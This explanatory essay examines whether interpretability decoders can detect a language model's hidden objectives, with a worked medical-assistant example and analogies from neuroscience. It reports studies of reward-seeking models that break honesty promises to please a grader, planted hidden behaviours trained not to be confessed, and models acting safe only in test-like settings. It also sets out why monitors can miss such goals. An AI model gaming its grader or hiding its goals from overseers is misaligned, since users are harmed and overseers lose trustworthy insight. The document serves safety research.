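# What a decoder trained on a model's outputs can and cannot reveal about its hidden objectives

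## What a hidden objective is and how decoders read a model's activations

A language model computes many numbers as it turns input text into output text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers mean, and some of its tools are themselves trained models. Here, a decoder is a trained model that takes in numbers from inside another model (the subject model) and produces something a person can use: a yes-or-no answer, a prediction of what the subject model will write next, or a one-sentence description.

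Safety researchers want to use decoders because a model could behave well in every test for a reason its developers would dislike, and the developers might discover that reason only once conditions changed. If the reason leaves a trace in the model's activations, a decoder might find it sooner. Whether the decoder can depends on what the subject model computes and on what the decoder's makers trained it to get right.

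### From text to activations to output

A company has built a model to answer medical questions, and a user writes that she has had a fever and a stiff neck since yesterday. The model splits her message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, and a second component processes each position separately. The lists at every layer and every token are the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 entries. The model uses the final list at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. It repeats this process until the answer is complete, in this case advice to go to hospital at once.

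Activations can hold steps that never reach the page. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model supplied "Austin". The word "Texas" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers nonetheless found internal activity that stood for Texas, and when they suppressed it and switched on the activity for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So an unstated intermediate state was there and was doing work. (This is one of their successes. By their own estimate the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

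### An objective the model does not state

Suppose the company trained its medical model by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training shifts the model towards whatever scores well. This could produce a model that gives good advice because it aims at the patient's recovery, or one that aims at the score and gives good advice because the grader scores it highly. The two models write the same things as long as the grader scores medical advice correctly.

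*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The paper compares this to an older failure, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The classifier relied little on signs of the disease, so it was accurate only while hospital and disease were correlated.

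A hidden objective is a goal that a model does not disclose and that shapes its behaviour, or would under some conditions. The definition includes goals that have had no effect yet. Score-seeking, for example, may not have altered any answer the medical model has given so far. It would surface (that is, change the model's outputs on the inputs under study) if the reply the grader prefers were not the one that best serves the patient. This could happen if the grader favours long, reassuring replies and the patient needs to be told to call an ambulance.

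Højmark and colleagues created that kind of separation by fine-tuning copies of one model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, one without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint of the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the late model was tracking the grader. The experiment needed no decoder, but someone had to guess beforehand which two motives to separate.

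A model "wants" a high score, in this sense, if changing what it believes about the score changes its behaviour. A model can also get high scores through habits that training happened to reinforce, without representing the grader at all. In that case, it has no goal about the grader for a decoder to find.

### Probes, and decoders that answer in words

The simplest decoder is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the recipe: run a set of labelled texts through the subject model, keep the activations from one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. For the medical model, researchers might gather some conversations in which a grader is plainly at work and others in which none is. A linear probe then computes

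p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b. That is all there is to it, which makes a probe cheap to train and easy to inspect. The price is that it answers a single question. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, probing finds only concepts that someone was already looking for, and had defined well enough to build a dataset around.

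In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) lifted that restriction by using a language model as the decoder. It takes in activations from the subject model and any question in plain English, and answers in plain English. The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, which in most of their experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers read activations from layer 15 of the original and insert them at the bottom of the copy, where the lists for ordinary words would go. The question follows as normal text.

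Another model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the training data. It wrote an instruction (adopt this goal, play this character, use this piece of information), a user's message, and a reply that followed the instruction. It then wrote questions and answers about the behaviour. If the instruction was to be a pirate, a question might be about the model's goal, with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas." There were 16,732 items, 4,670 of them about goals. Training raised the probability that the decoder gives o1's answer when it receives the activations and the question.

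Given the activations on the instruction itself, the decoder could have learned just to copy the instruction's words from them. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld those activations in part of the training and gave the decoder only the ones from later text, which still carry some trace of the instruction because attention has moved information forward.

In the hardest test, the subject model was told to impersonate one of 25 scientists. The decoder received activations from the user's messages only, and GPT-4 matched its answers to a name. This method was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than having GPT-4 read the entire conversation. In one case, the visible reply mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. When asked for the assistant's most famous discovery, the decoder answered information theory, which fits only Shannon.

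A decoder can therefore recover things that the visible conversation leaves open. But the identity was in the prompt, a few tokens earlier, and the training answers describe what an instruction said. Nobody measured whether the subject model had adopted the goal. o1 even wrote the replies, because it followed the instructions better than the subject model did. Pan and colleagues warn that training on activations without ground-truth labels may teach the decoder to hallucinate. Nobody instructed the medical model to pursue a high score, so a LatentQA decoder would have to generalize well beyond its training to answer correctly about that goal.

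### What the decoder has to get right

Training improves a decoder at whatever its makers score it on, its training target. Errors that leave that score alone cost it nothing. Four targets are in common use, and for the woman with the stiff neck they look like this:

| Training target | What the decoder must reproduce |
|---|---|
| Labels | "Yes" to the question of whether a grader is at work in this conversation |
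| Outputs | The model's reply: go to hospital at once |
| Surrounding text | Her own words about the fever and the stiff neck |
| Activations | The 4,096 numbers themselves |

Probes and LatentQA learn from labels, so someone has to know the right answers beforehand. Outputs are far easier to come by, since any text will do. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, first trained their decoder to continue a passage of web text from the subject model's activations on an earlier stretch of it, with the real continuation standing in for the model's own output. (Matching the model's own predictions worked about as well, or slightly worse.)

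Surrounding text is an equally plentiful training target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that is trained first to reconstruct the input text from activations, then to answer questions about that text. Many decoders are trained on a mix of targets. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) combined labelled questions with predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from.

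The best-known tool that aims at the activations themselves is the sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually many more of them than an activation has entries, and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training pushes the sum close to h while keeping nearly all the weights at zero, so only a few dictionary items are active at a time. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate an item and names it, for example "legal liability". Training requires no labels, which makes the method attractive for finding goals that investigators have not thought of.

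However, the method loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-item dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also describe dictionaries trained on general text that had no good item for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries trained on chats did. A dictionary could also lack an item for "what the grader will like" if its training text didn't suit that concept.

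In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

### Models with a known secret

To test whether any of these tools can detect a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. They make one and call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some were trained on example conversations, others on documents describing the behaviour. Many then revealed the behaviour when asked, which a model good at concealment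 would be unlikely to do, so the researchers trained them again not to reveal it.

How much interpretability tools helped depended on how the models were trained. For models that had learned from documents and gone through the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised an automated investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from conversations, the tools made almost no difference. A decoder that succeeds on one organism may therefore succeed because of how that organism was made. If the medical model has an objective tied to its score, that objective would be a by-product of ordinary training rather than one planted deliberately.

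### Three questions for any decoder

Suppose a decoder reads the medical model's activations and returns the sentence "The assistant is trying to get a high score." Before acting on it, an overseer would need to settle whether the information is in the activations, whether the model uses it, and whether the decoder is reporting it or producing the answer some other way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) covers the first two questions by defining an explanation in terms of what information an activation represents and how that information influences the output. The third question is separate, and it is often the hardest to settle when the decoder is fluent.

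Information counts as decodable if a tool can predict it from the activations better than chance, which is a weak standard. Belinkov notes that probes perform reasonably well even on networks with random weights, so an accuracy of, say, 87.8% means little without a baseline.

Decoding information from a model's activations, however accurately, doesn't establish that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could learn to predict a property from models' activations even though the training data made that property useless for the models' task. Researchers can establish use by altering the activations and watching how the behaviour changes, as with the swap of Texas for California. Højmark and colleagues cite a case close to the medical one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's probes could distinguish training environments that were easier to cheat in from those that were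 harder. Pushing the activations away from the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model used the information that could be decoded.

Even a correct answer may not come from the activations. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe can learn the task on its own, so that its accuracy reflects its own ability. The standard check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to scramble the labels and train the probe again. A probe that still scores well has been memorising. The useful measure is the gap between its scores on real and scrambled labels, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity. Testing a probe on a new kind of data can be just as revealing. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests scored 99.6% on the kind of data it had trained on and 29.5% on an unfamiliar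 set, which suggests it had picked up surface patterns in the wording.

A decoder that is itself a language model can go wrong in more ways, because it already has extensive knowledge of medicine, patients and how companies train AI. It might recover the user's message from the activations and draw conclusions from that text, as any reader could, a shortcut known as text inversion. It might also confabulate, producing a fluent and specific statement that the activations do not support. For example, "The assistant is trying to get a high score" is plausible for almost any model trained by reinforcement learning, so a decoder could write it without finding evidence for it in this model's activations.

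## Why predicting outputs gives a decoder no reason to report some goals

Suppose the medical model does aim at its score, and its developers train a decoder to predict its replies from its activations. The decoder learns to pick up whatever helps it predict the next word, such as the patient's symptoms and the language she writes in. Whether the model's aim helps depends on how much it changes the replies, which we can measure using information theory.

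### What knowing the goal is worth

Decoders that predict text usually learn from log loss. The decoder assigns a probability to every possible output, and when the real output y arrives it pays a penalty in bits:

loss = −log₂ p(y)

The decoder's loss is zero for an output it gave probability 1, one bit for probability 1/2, and two bits for probability 1/4.

Let Y be the model's output, G its goal, and Z everything else the decoder has to go on, such as the reply so far and the other concepts it has read from the activations. With Z alone, an ideal decoder pays H(Y|Z) on average, which is the uncertainty about the output that remains after seeing Z. If it also learns the goal, it pays H(Y|Z,G). The saving is called the conditional mutual information:

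I(Y;G|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,G)

This is how much the best possible prediction of the output improves when someone who already knows everything else also learns the goal. Z must exclude the goal, because a decoder that already had it would gain nothing from receiving it again.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, proved that this quantity is not peculiar to log loss. When the output has at least three possible values, every scoring rule that meets one consistency requirement gives the same measure, up to a constant factor. (The requirement is that re-describing the output, without losing anything relevant, must not make the extra information more valuable.)

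Now take two versions of the medical model, one aiming at recovery and the other at the score, and let a coin toss decide which of them the decoder is reading. In 9,999 contexts out of 10,000, the goal makes no difference to the answer. In the remaining one, the patient needs to hear something unwelcome, and each version gives its own predictable answer. A decoder that doesn't know the goal can do no better there than 50–50, at a cost of one bit. A decoder that knows the goal pays nothing. The average saving is

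(1/10,000) × 1 bit + (9,999/10,000) × 0 bits = 0.0001 bits per answer.

Suppose a concept for the topic of the conversation saves half a bit on every answer. That is 5,000 times as much as knowing the goal saves. If the model with the goal and the model without it never differ on the training data, knowing the goal saves nothing.

The formula assumes a decoder that draws every possible conclusion from Z, which real decoders don't. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which in the formal sense carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans, although they are of little use without the key. A limited decoder can gain from hearing something it could in principle have worked out, so its actual saving may exceed I(Y;G|Z). Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how to measure such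 savings for real probes: train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the representation of interest, then subtract. The zero is sturdier. If two goals lead to the same answers throughout the training data, learning which one the model has gives even a weak decoder no clue about the answer. (An exception would be a goal that worked like a cipher key, so that knowing it made the rest of the activations easier to read.)

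### Goals that never vary

The coin toss in the example gives the decoder more reason to report the goal than it may have in practice. Developers normally train a decoder on one subject model, and that model may have the same goal in every conversation. G is then a constant, so information about it does not improve the decoder's predictions, even if the goal shapes every reply. The decoder can store the goal's effects in its weights as facts about how this model writes, without representing the goal as something the model has.

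One way around this is to compare the model with a second one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared each of 33 model organisms with the model it was fine-tuned from. Both models were run on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the difference in their activations was averaged over the first five tokens. This difference often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI investigator given this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

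This is encouraging, but the organisms were easy cases because their training data was narrow. Mixing ordinary text into that data removed most of the trace. The method also needs an earlier copy of the model that lacks the goal. If the goal grew slowly during reinforcement learning, it may be unclear which copy lacks it.

### A bottleneck with few slots

If reporting a goal doesn't reduce a decoder's prediction error, training without a bottleneck neither rewards nor penalizes reporting it. A bottleneck makes concepts compete for limited space. Huang and colleagues' Predictive Concept Decoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts but lets through only 16 at each token. If 16 other concepts each reduce the error more than the goal does, the decoder leaves the goal out.

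The encoder picks concepts anew at every token, so in principle it could leave the goal out of 9,999 contexts and include it in the one where it reduces the prediction loss by a whole bit. But it would have to learn to do this from very few examples. Huang and colleagues trained their preferred version on 72 million tokens, and the encoder read 16 tokens of each passage, which makes at most 4.5 million passages. If one passage in 10,000 depended on the goal, training would include at most about 450 examples from which to learn a concept for it.

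Work on sparse autoencoders suggests how hard that is. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average training update is proportional to how often the feature is active. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an autoencoder never learned a dictionary item for purple underparts because so few birds in a set of photographs had them. A goal may be harder to learn than a visible trait from the same number of examples, because the encoder must first discover that some otherwise unrelated answers have a common cause.

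Huang and colleagues trained the main version of their decoder to predict how a web page continued, and no goal of the subject model could have influenced what the page's author wrote. When they trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the subject model's output probabilities instead of its activations, the quality of the concepts levelled off early. They suggest that this objective may be too "easy" and so give a sparser training signal. This explanation fits the argument here, but they did not test it.

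### How a goal stays out of the outputs

The simplest case is a goal whose trigger is absent from the decoder's training texts. A model might behave differently only when its input contains a certain phrase or does not look like a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models can learn to appear safe only in test-like situations. In some of its experiments, a hidden shortcut of this general kind became more common while the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved. If the trigger is always present or always absent in a decoder's training texts, the outputs contain no evidence that the model's behavior depends on it.

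A decoder can also fail to report a goal that influences every answer when an innocent goal would lead to the same outputs. This applies to the medical model while its grader is accurate. The model may produce each reply by aiming for a high score, and suppressing that aim inside the model might change the replies considerably. But the decoder can predict the replies equally well whether it describes the model's goal as a high score or the patient's recovery.

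Finally, a goal's effect on the outputs may be real but too small to matter to the loss. Suppose one goal makes the model choose "should" over "could" 51% of the time, and another goal makes it do so 49% of the time. Knowing the goal then saves about 0.0003 bits on each such choice. Subliminal learning may be an effect of this size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes develops a preference for cats as well. The paper's title attributes this to LoRA, a common and inexpensive fine-tuning method. Even so, the numbers must have contained some information about the obsession with cats, and few people would expect a decoder to predict the next number better by finding it.

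More training data of the same kind can help only when a goal has a small effect on the outputs. If the goal affects outputs only when a trigger is present, and the trigger is missing from the data, the decoder needs data that contains it. If two goals lead to the same outputs, someone has to find or build a situation in which they lead to different ones.

### Setting the grader against the user

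Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, built such situations for reward-seeking. They used invented documents, about 4,600 for each fictional state of affairs, because a capable model may disbelieve a prompt that simply states what the grader likes, or recognise it as a test. The documents described what various parties preferred but never how AI models behaved, so that a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

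Most of the preferences were about trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

In early trials the researchers changed the model's belief about one party at a time, and this failed. A model that learned that one party liked double quotes would infer that the others did too, so a change in its code didn't show whom it was trying to please. They therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite preferences, and trained another copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Their measure, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, comes to this when the second party is the users:

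grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants double and users want single) − (rate of double quotes when the grader wants single and users want double)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and zero if it ignores both.

The researchers first tried this on models whose loyalties they had planted. On short Python tasks, a model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method did less well with a model trained to please users, which scored as slightly favoring the grader in three of the four evaluations. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained until it cheated on coding tests. Its average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model before that training.

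They then made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. When the conflict was between two other parties, the gap between them changed little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents or more deferential to everyone. The rise was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others, and it comes from a single training run.

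The late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 87% of the time when it held the other belief about the grader. Its rate before any of this fine-tuning was close to 87%, so the belief that honesty was rewarded changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

We can put these rates into the formula for a decoder that predicts whether the model will break its promise, with the two late copies mixed equally. Knowing which belief the model holds about the grader saves about 0.5 bits per prediction, as much as the topic concept in the earlier example. For the early checkpoint, it saves about 0.02 bits. So the model's belief about its grader can be very informative about its outputs, but here it was informative because researchers had constructed a conflict between pleasing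 the grader and serving the user. When both goals lead to the same code, knowing the belief doesn't help the decoder predict the output.

Ordinary training may not supply such conflicts. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add examples on which the right and wrong goals diverge. Højmark and colleagues point out that this can fail with a reward-seeker, because a grader scores the new examples too, and a model that correctly anticipates the grader will do well on them. More diverse training might even make reward-seeking more likely, as it does in the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*.

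### Would a silent goal do any harm?

Nobody needs to know about a goal that never affects what a model writes or does. But a decoder's training data can only show that a goal has had no effect so far, on the inputs in that data.

Deployment alone could take the medical model outside that range. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking is likely to generalise badly where oversight is missing or mistaken. With no grader present, what the model was tracking is no longer defined, so its past good behaviour is a poor guide. With a flawed grader, the model pursues what looks correct. And if it was pleasing the grader only to protect some other aim, it has no reason to continue once the grader has lost its power. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's reward-seeking is probably not strategic in this way, and that models more likely treat reward as an end in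 itself. That makes a long-planned betrayal less likely, but it doesn't protect patients if the model's grader prefers reassurance.

Log loss weights each context by how often it occurs, but an overseer also has to consider how bad the outcome would be. A difference in one answer out of 10,000 has a negligible effect on the decoder's loss. If the medical model answers ten million questions a day, that difference affects a thousand people daily, and they may be the ones who most needed to hear unwelcome news.

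### What a decoder may report without being paid for it

An output-trained decoder might still report a silent goal. If two decoders predict outputs equally well but only one would mention the goal when asked, the loss doesn't favour either, so which one training produces depends on how the decoder generalises. The same problem arises in eliciting latent knowledge, where a reporter that answers truthfully and one that predicts its overseer's answers can behave identically in training.

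It is reasonable to hope that the decoder generalises well. Web text describes many flatterers and students who study only for the exam, and predicting such text requires some concept of doing something for approval. If the medical model represents its own aim in a similar way, a decoder could recognise that aim even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

Huang and colleagues took activations from a message that said only "Hi.", added a vector for one of 58 concepts, and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The decoder named the concept far more often than the subject model did, although it had never trained on activations altered in this way. But the concepts included oceans, bags and denim, which web pages mention constantly, so the decoder had good reason to learn them and was recognising familiar concepts in an unfamiliar setting. *When Activation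 Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that activation oracles, which also train on labelled questions, can go further and recover information that fine-tuning put into a model and that the input text lacks.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a less hopeful result. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, to establish whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe trained on labels for the hint's causal role could detect that role in the activations. The natural language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Monitors recovered little about its role from those descriptions, from an activation oracle's text, or from the output of a simpler tool that lists the words an activation most favours. The oracle received only one generic request, so a more specific question might have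 revealed more.

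## Motor preparation and working memory: brain states that produce no output

A hidden goal can shape what a system does later without changing what it does now. Some brain states can do the same. Neuroscientists who study them often have an advantage over AI researchers because they know what the state represents, having shown the monkey where to reach or the volunteer what to remember. Recordings of neurons clearly show preparation for a movement while the muscles stay still. For some short-term memories, researchers still disagree about whether there is any neural activity to record.

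### Preparing to reach while holding still

A monkey sees a target but has to keep its hand still until a go signal. While it waits, neurons in its motor cortex fire in patterns that depend on the coming reach. Motor cortex connects to the spinal cord and will drive the arm a moment later, yet the muscles don't contract. The standard explanation was that the waiting activity is a weaker version of the movement activity, too weak to cause movement.

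Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the activity cancels out instead. Suppose the force of a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates:

force = r₁ + r₂

Both neurons start at 2, so the force is 4. If the first rises to 3 and the second falls to 1, the brain's state changes but the force stays at 4. Changes along this direction, (1, −1), are output-null. Going from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises the force to 6, so changes along (1, 1) are output-potent. Any change in the two rates is a mix of these two directions.

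A decoder fitted only to force learns to add the two firing rates, so it returns 4 for both (2, 2) and (3, 1). More data of the same kind won't help distinguish these states, just as it won't help distinguish two goals that lead to the same answers. If n neurons drive m muscles through fixed weights, neural activity can change in at least n − m independent directions without affecting any muscle. Motor cortex has far more neurons than the arm has muscles, so there are many such directions.

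The difference between the two states can still affect the force a moment later. Suppose that at the go signal the first neuron's rate doubles and the second's stays the same. Then (2, 2) becomes (4, 2), with a force of 6, and (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), with a force of 7. A decoder must therefore distinguish the two states to predict the force one step ahead accurately.

Kaufman and colleagues recorded from primary motor cortex, the neighbouring premotor cortex and arm muscles while monkeys made straight and curved reaches. They couldn't measure the real weights from neurons to muscles directly, so they estimated them. They summarised the neural recordings as six patterns of activity across the population and the muscle recordings as three, then fitted a linear map from neurons to muscles using data from the movements themselves. That gave three output-potent dimensions and three output-null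 ones. During the waiting period, which they hadn't used in the fit, activity varied with the coming reach several times as strongly in the null dimensions as in the potent ones. This suggests that it wasn't just a weak copy of the movement activity. Activity in premotor cortex showed a similar pattern relative to primary motor cortex, which suggests that one brain area can prepare something without passing it on to the next.

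Not everyone accepts the account. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found a different mechanism for the eye movements with which monkeys follow a moving object. In the area they recorded, preparatory changes in firing rate predicted the movement, which counts against a null space there. They propose that the area sets a gain, meaning how strongly visual motion drives the eye. In simplified form:

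eye speed = gain × visual motion

While nothing on the screen moves, the eye stays still whether the gain is 2 or 3. Once something moves at speed 5, the eye moves at speed 10 or 15, depending on the gain. The preparation is invisible in the output at first because the gain is multiplied by a speed of zero, so no cancellation is needed.

In both accounts, preparatory activity has a function. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null factors as essential to the overall computation, although they don't drive the muscles directly. Activity is null only relative to a particular receiver, so choosing a different receiver produces a different null space. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* applied the same analysis to many regions of the mouse brain, which first required choosing a receiver. It defined the movement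 dimensions by their similarity to activity in the nuclei that drive licking.

### A memory that appears after a flash

Working memory lets a person hold a picture in mind for a few seconds after it disappears. On the traditional view, some neurons keep firing for as long as the memory lasts. *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes an alternative in which temporary changes in the connections between neurons hold the memory, so no neurons need to fire. A recording of neural activity would then miss the memory. But the altered connections would change how the network responds to its next input, so an experimenter could give the network the same input each time and look for differences in the response.

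Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, tried this with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). In one experiment, 19 volunteers saw two striped patches and had to remember the tilt of both. They knew which patch they would be tested on first, so they could set the other aside until later. The decoder compared the pattern of voltages on each trial with the patterns on other trials, sorted by tilt. It could read the attended tilt until the end of the recording period, but its accuracy for the unattended tilt fell to chance about half a second after the patches appeared.

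A bright flash then appeared, carrying no information about either tilt. Starting 172 milliseconds after the flash, the decoder could also read the unattended tilt for a little over a tenth of a second. The effect was small, and when averaged over a longer window it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

In another experiment, with 30 volunteers, a cue told people which of the two tilts they could forget. After the flash, the tilt they still needed was decodable and the forgotten one was not, although both had been on the screen. This is evidence that the flash did not simply reactivate traces of whatever the eye had recently seen. People also answered more accurately on trials where the needed tilt was easier to decode. In a third experiment, the flash had no detectable effect on how well 20 other volunteers remembered, so the method, which Wolff and colleagues compare to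 sonar, seems to have exposed the memory without changing it.

### Were the memories silent?

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that the unattended memories had been active all along. They ran the decoder on alpha power, the strength of the brain's 8–12 Hz rhythm, instead of on the raw voltage. This let them decode the unattended tilt throughout the wait, before any flash, but still not the forgotten tilt.

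They also reanalyzed the voltage with more statistical power. When they smoothed the signal before decoding and pooled trials across participants, decoding of the unattended tilt reached p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold. When they selected the sessions with the clearest signals and tested them on separate trials, the tilt was decodable over the whole delay.

If the memory was already active, the flash must have made it easier to read other than by reactivating it. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the flash may reduce noise by making trials more alike, without changing the signal, or may briefly strengthen the existing pattern. The voltages varied less from trial to trial after the flash. In a simulated network that stored its memory silently, a neutral input made trials vary more, because it revived the memory on only some of them.

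The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Alpha power may follow where people direct their attention, and a volunteer could have remembered a tilt as a location. Barbosa and colleagues accept this possibility, although even then some ongoing activity carried the information. In a *Correction* (2022), they withdrew one sentence and a small inset graph about the moments around the flash because their baseline method had introduced a spurious signal, but the alpha-power result stands. They also allow that silent storage may occur elsewhere. Unlike flashes, magnetic pulses to the brain affect memory performance and make trials more variable. The silent model predicts this, but small differences in coil position could also add variability.

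*Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, a later study that used coloured items, adopts the more cautious term "activity-quiescent". *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) still describes two competing explanations: the flash may perturb a network that stores the memory, or it may raise the signal above the noise. Both may be right in different circumstances. In *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression*, a remembered location could be read continuously from the ongoing signal when remembering it was people's only task. Once they had a second task, it could no longer be read there, but a neutral display made it readable again.

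For this dataset, Barbosa and colleagues have the better case. The original decoder's failure before the flash showed only that one tool, used on one kind of signal with a limited number of trials, couldn't find the memory. If an overseer's decoder finds no sign of a goal in a model's activations, that is similarly limited evidence that the goal is absent.

### Directions that barely affect the next token

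A language model's last step resembles the map from neurons to muscles. The model multiplies its final activation by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every possible next token. But while neurons outnumber muscles, GPT-2 Small has only 768 numbers in each activation and 50,257 tokens to score, so these dimensions don't force any direction to be null.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's activations by how much the model's output scores respond to each. The response was close to zero for roughly the last dozen. They found that training had produced a few neurons in the final layer that have large weights and add almost exclusively to these directions.

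These neurons work through normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before the model scores tokens. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3 and a neuron adds 4 in a null direction. The total length is now 5, so rescaling shrinks the part that affects the scores to three-fifths of what it would have been. If two candidate tokens had scores of 4 and 2, they now have 2.4 and 1.2. The same token is still ahead, but its probability against the other drops from 88% to 77%. When Stolfo and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, much of these neurons' effect disappeared, while randomly chosen neurons had about as much effect as before.

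So even at the last step, these directions don't affect which token ranks first, but they do affect how confident the model is. A decoder scored only on the top token would have no use for them, and one scored on probabilities would have some use for them, but not much. A sparse autoencoder can pick them up whether or not they affect the output, because it has to reproduce the activations. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that lie along these directions and track the model's uncertainty.

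The same directions matter more earlier in the network. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) call the 5% of directions that least affect the scores the dark space, which has 205 directions in the models they tested. They gave models a string of 64 random tokens twice in a row, which models normally copy almost perfectly. Then they replaced the dark-space part of the activations with that from a different string, over four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, most swaps in the early and middle layers reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. Swaps in other directions, matched for the damage they did to ordinary text prediction, left copying largely intact.

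They also gave the models passages containing a planted fact that contradicts common knowledge. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% after the researchers shuffled the dark parts among the token positions in four later layers, compared with 81% under the matched control. Recall of facts about cities, tested without a passage, hardly changed. The effects were much milder in Llama-3.1-8B (83% fell to 65%), so models differ in how much they rely on these directions.

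If the medical model works like Qwen3-8B, whether it follows the hospital's written protocol or falls back on its training could depend on activity in the dark space, which the final scoring step would almost entirely discard. Later layers convert that activity into a form that does affect the scores. Tools that apply the scoring step directly to a middle layer and list the words it favours necessarily miss this activity. A decoder trained on the model's outputs could still detect it, because it changes those outputs.

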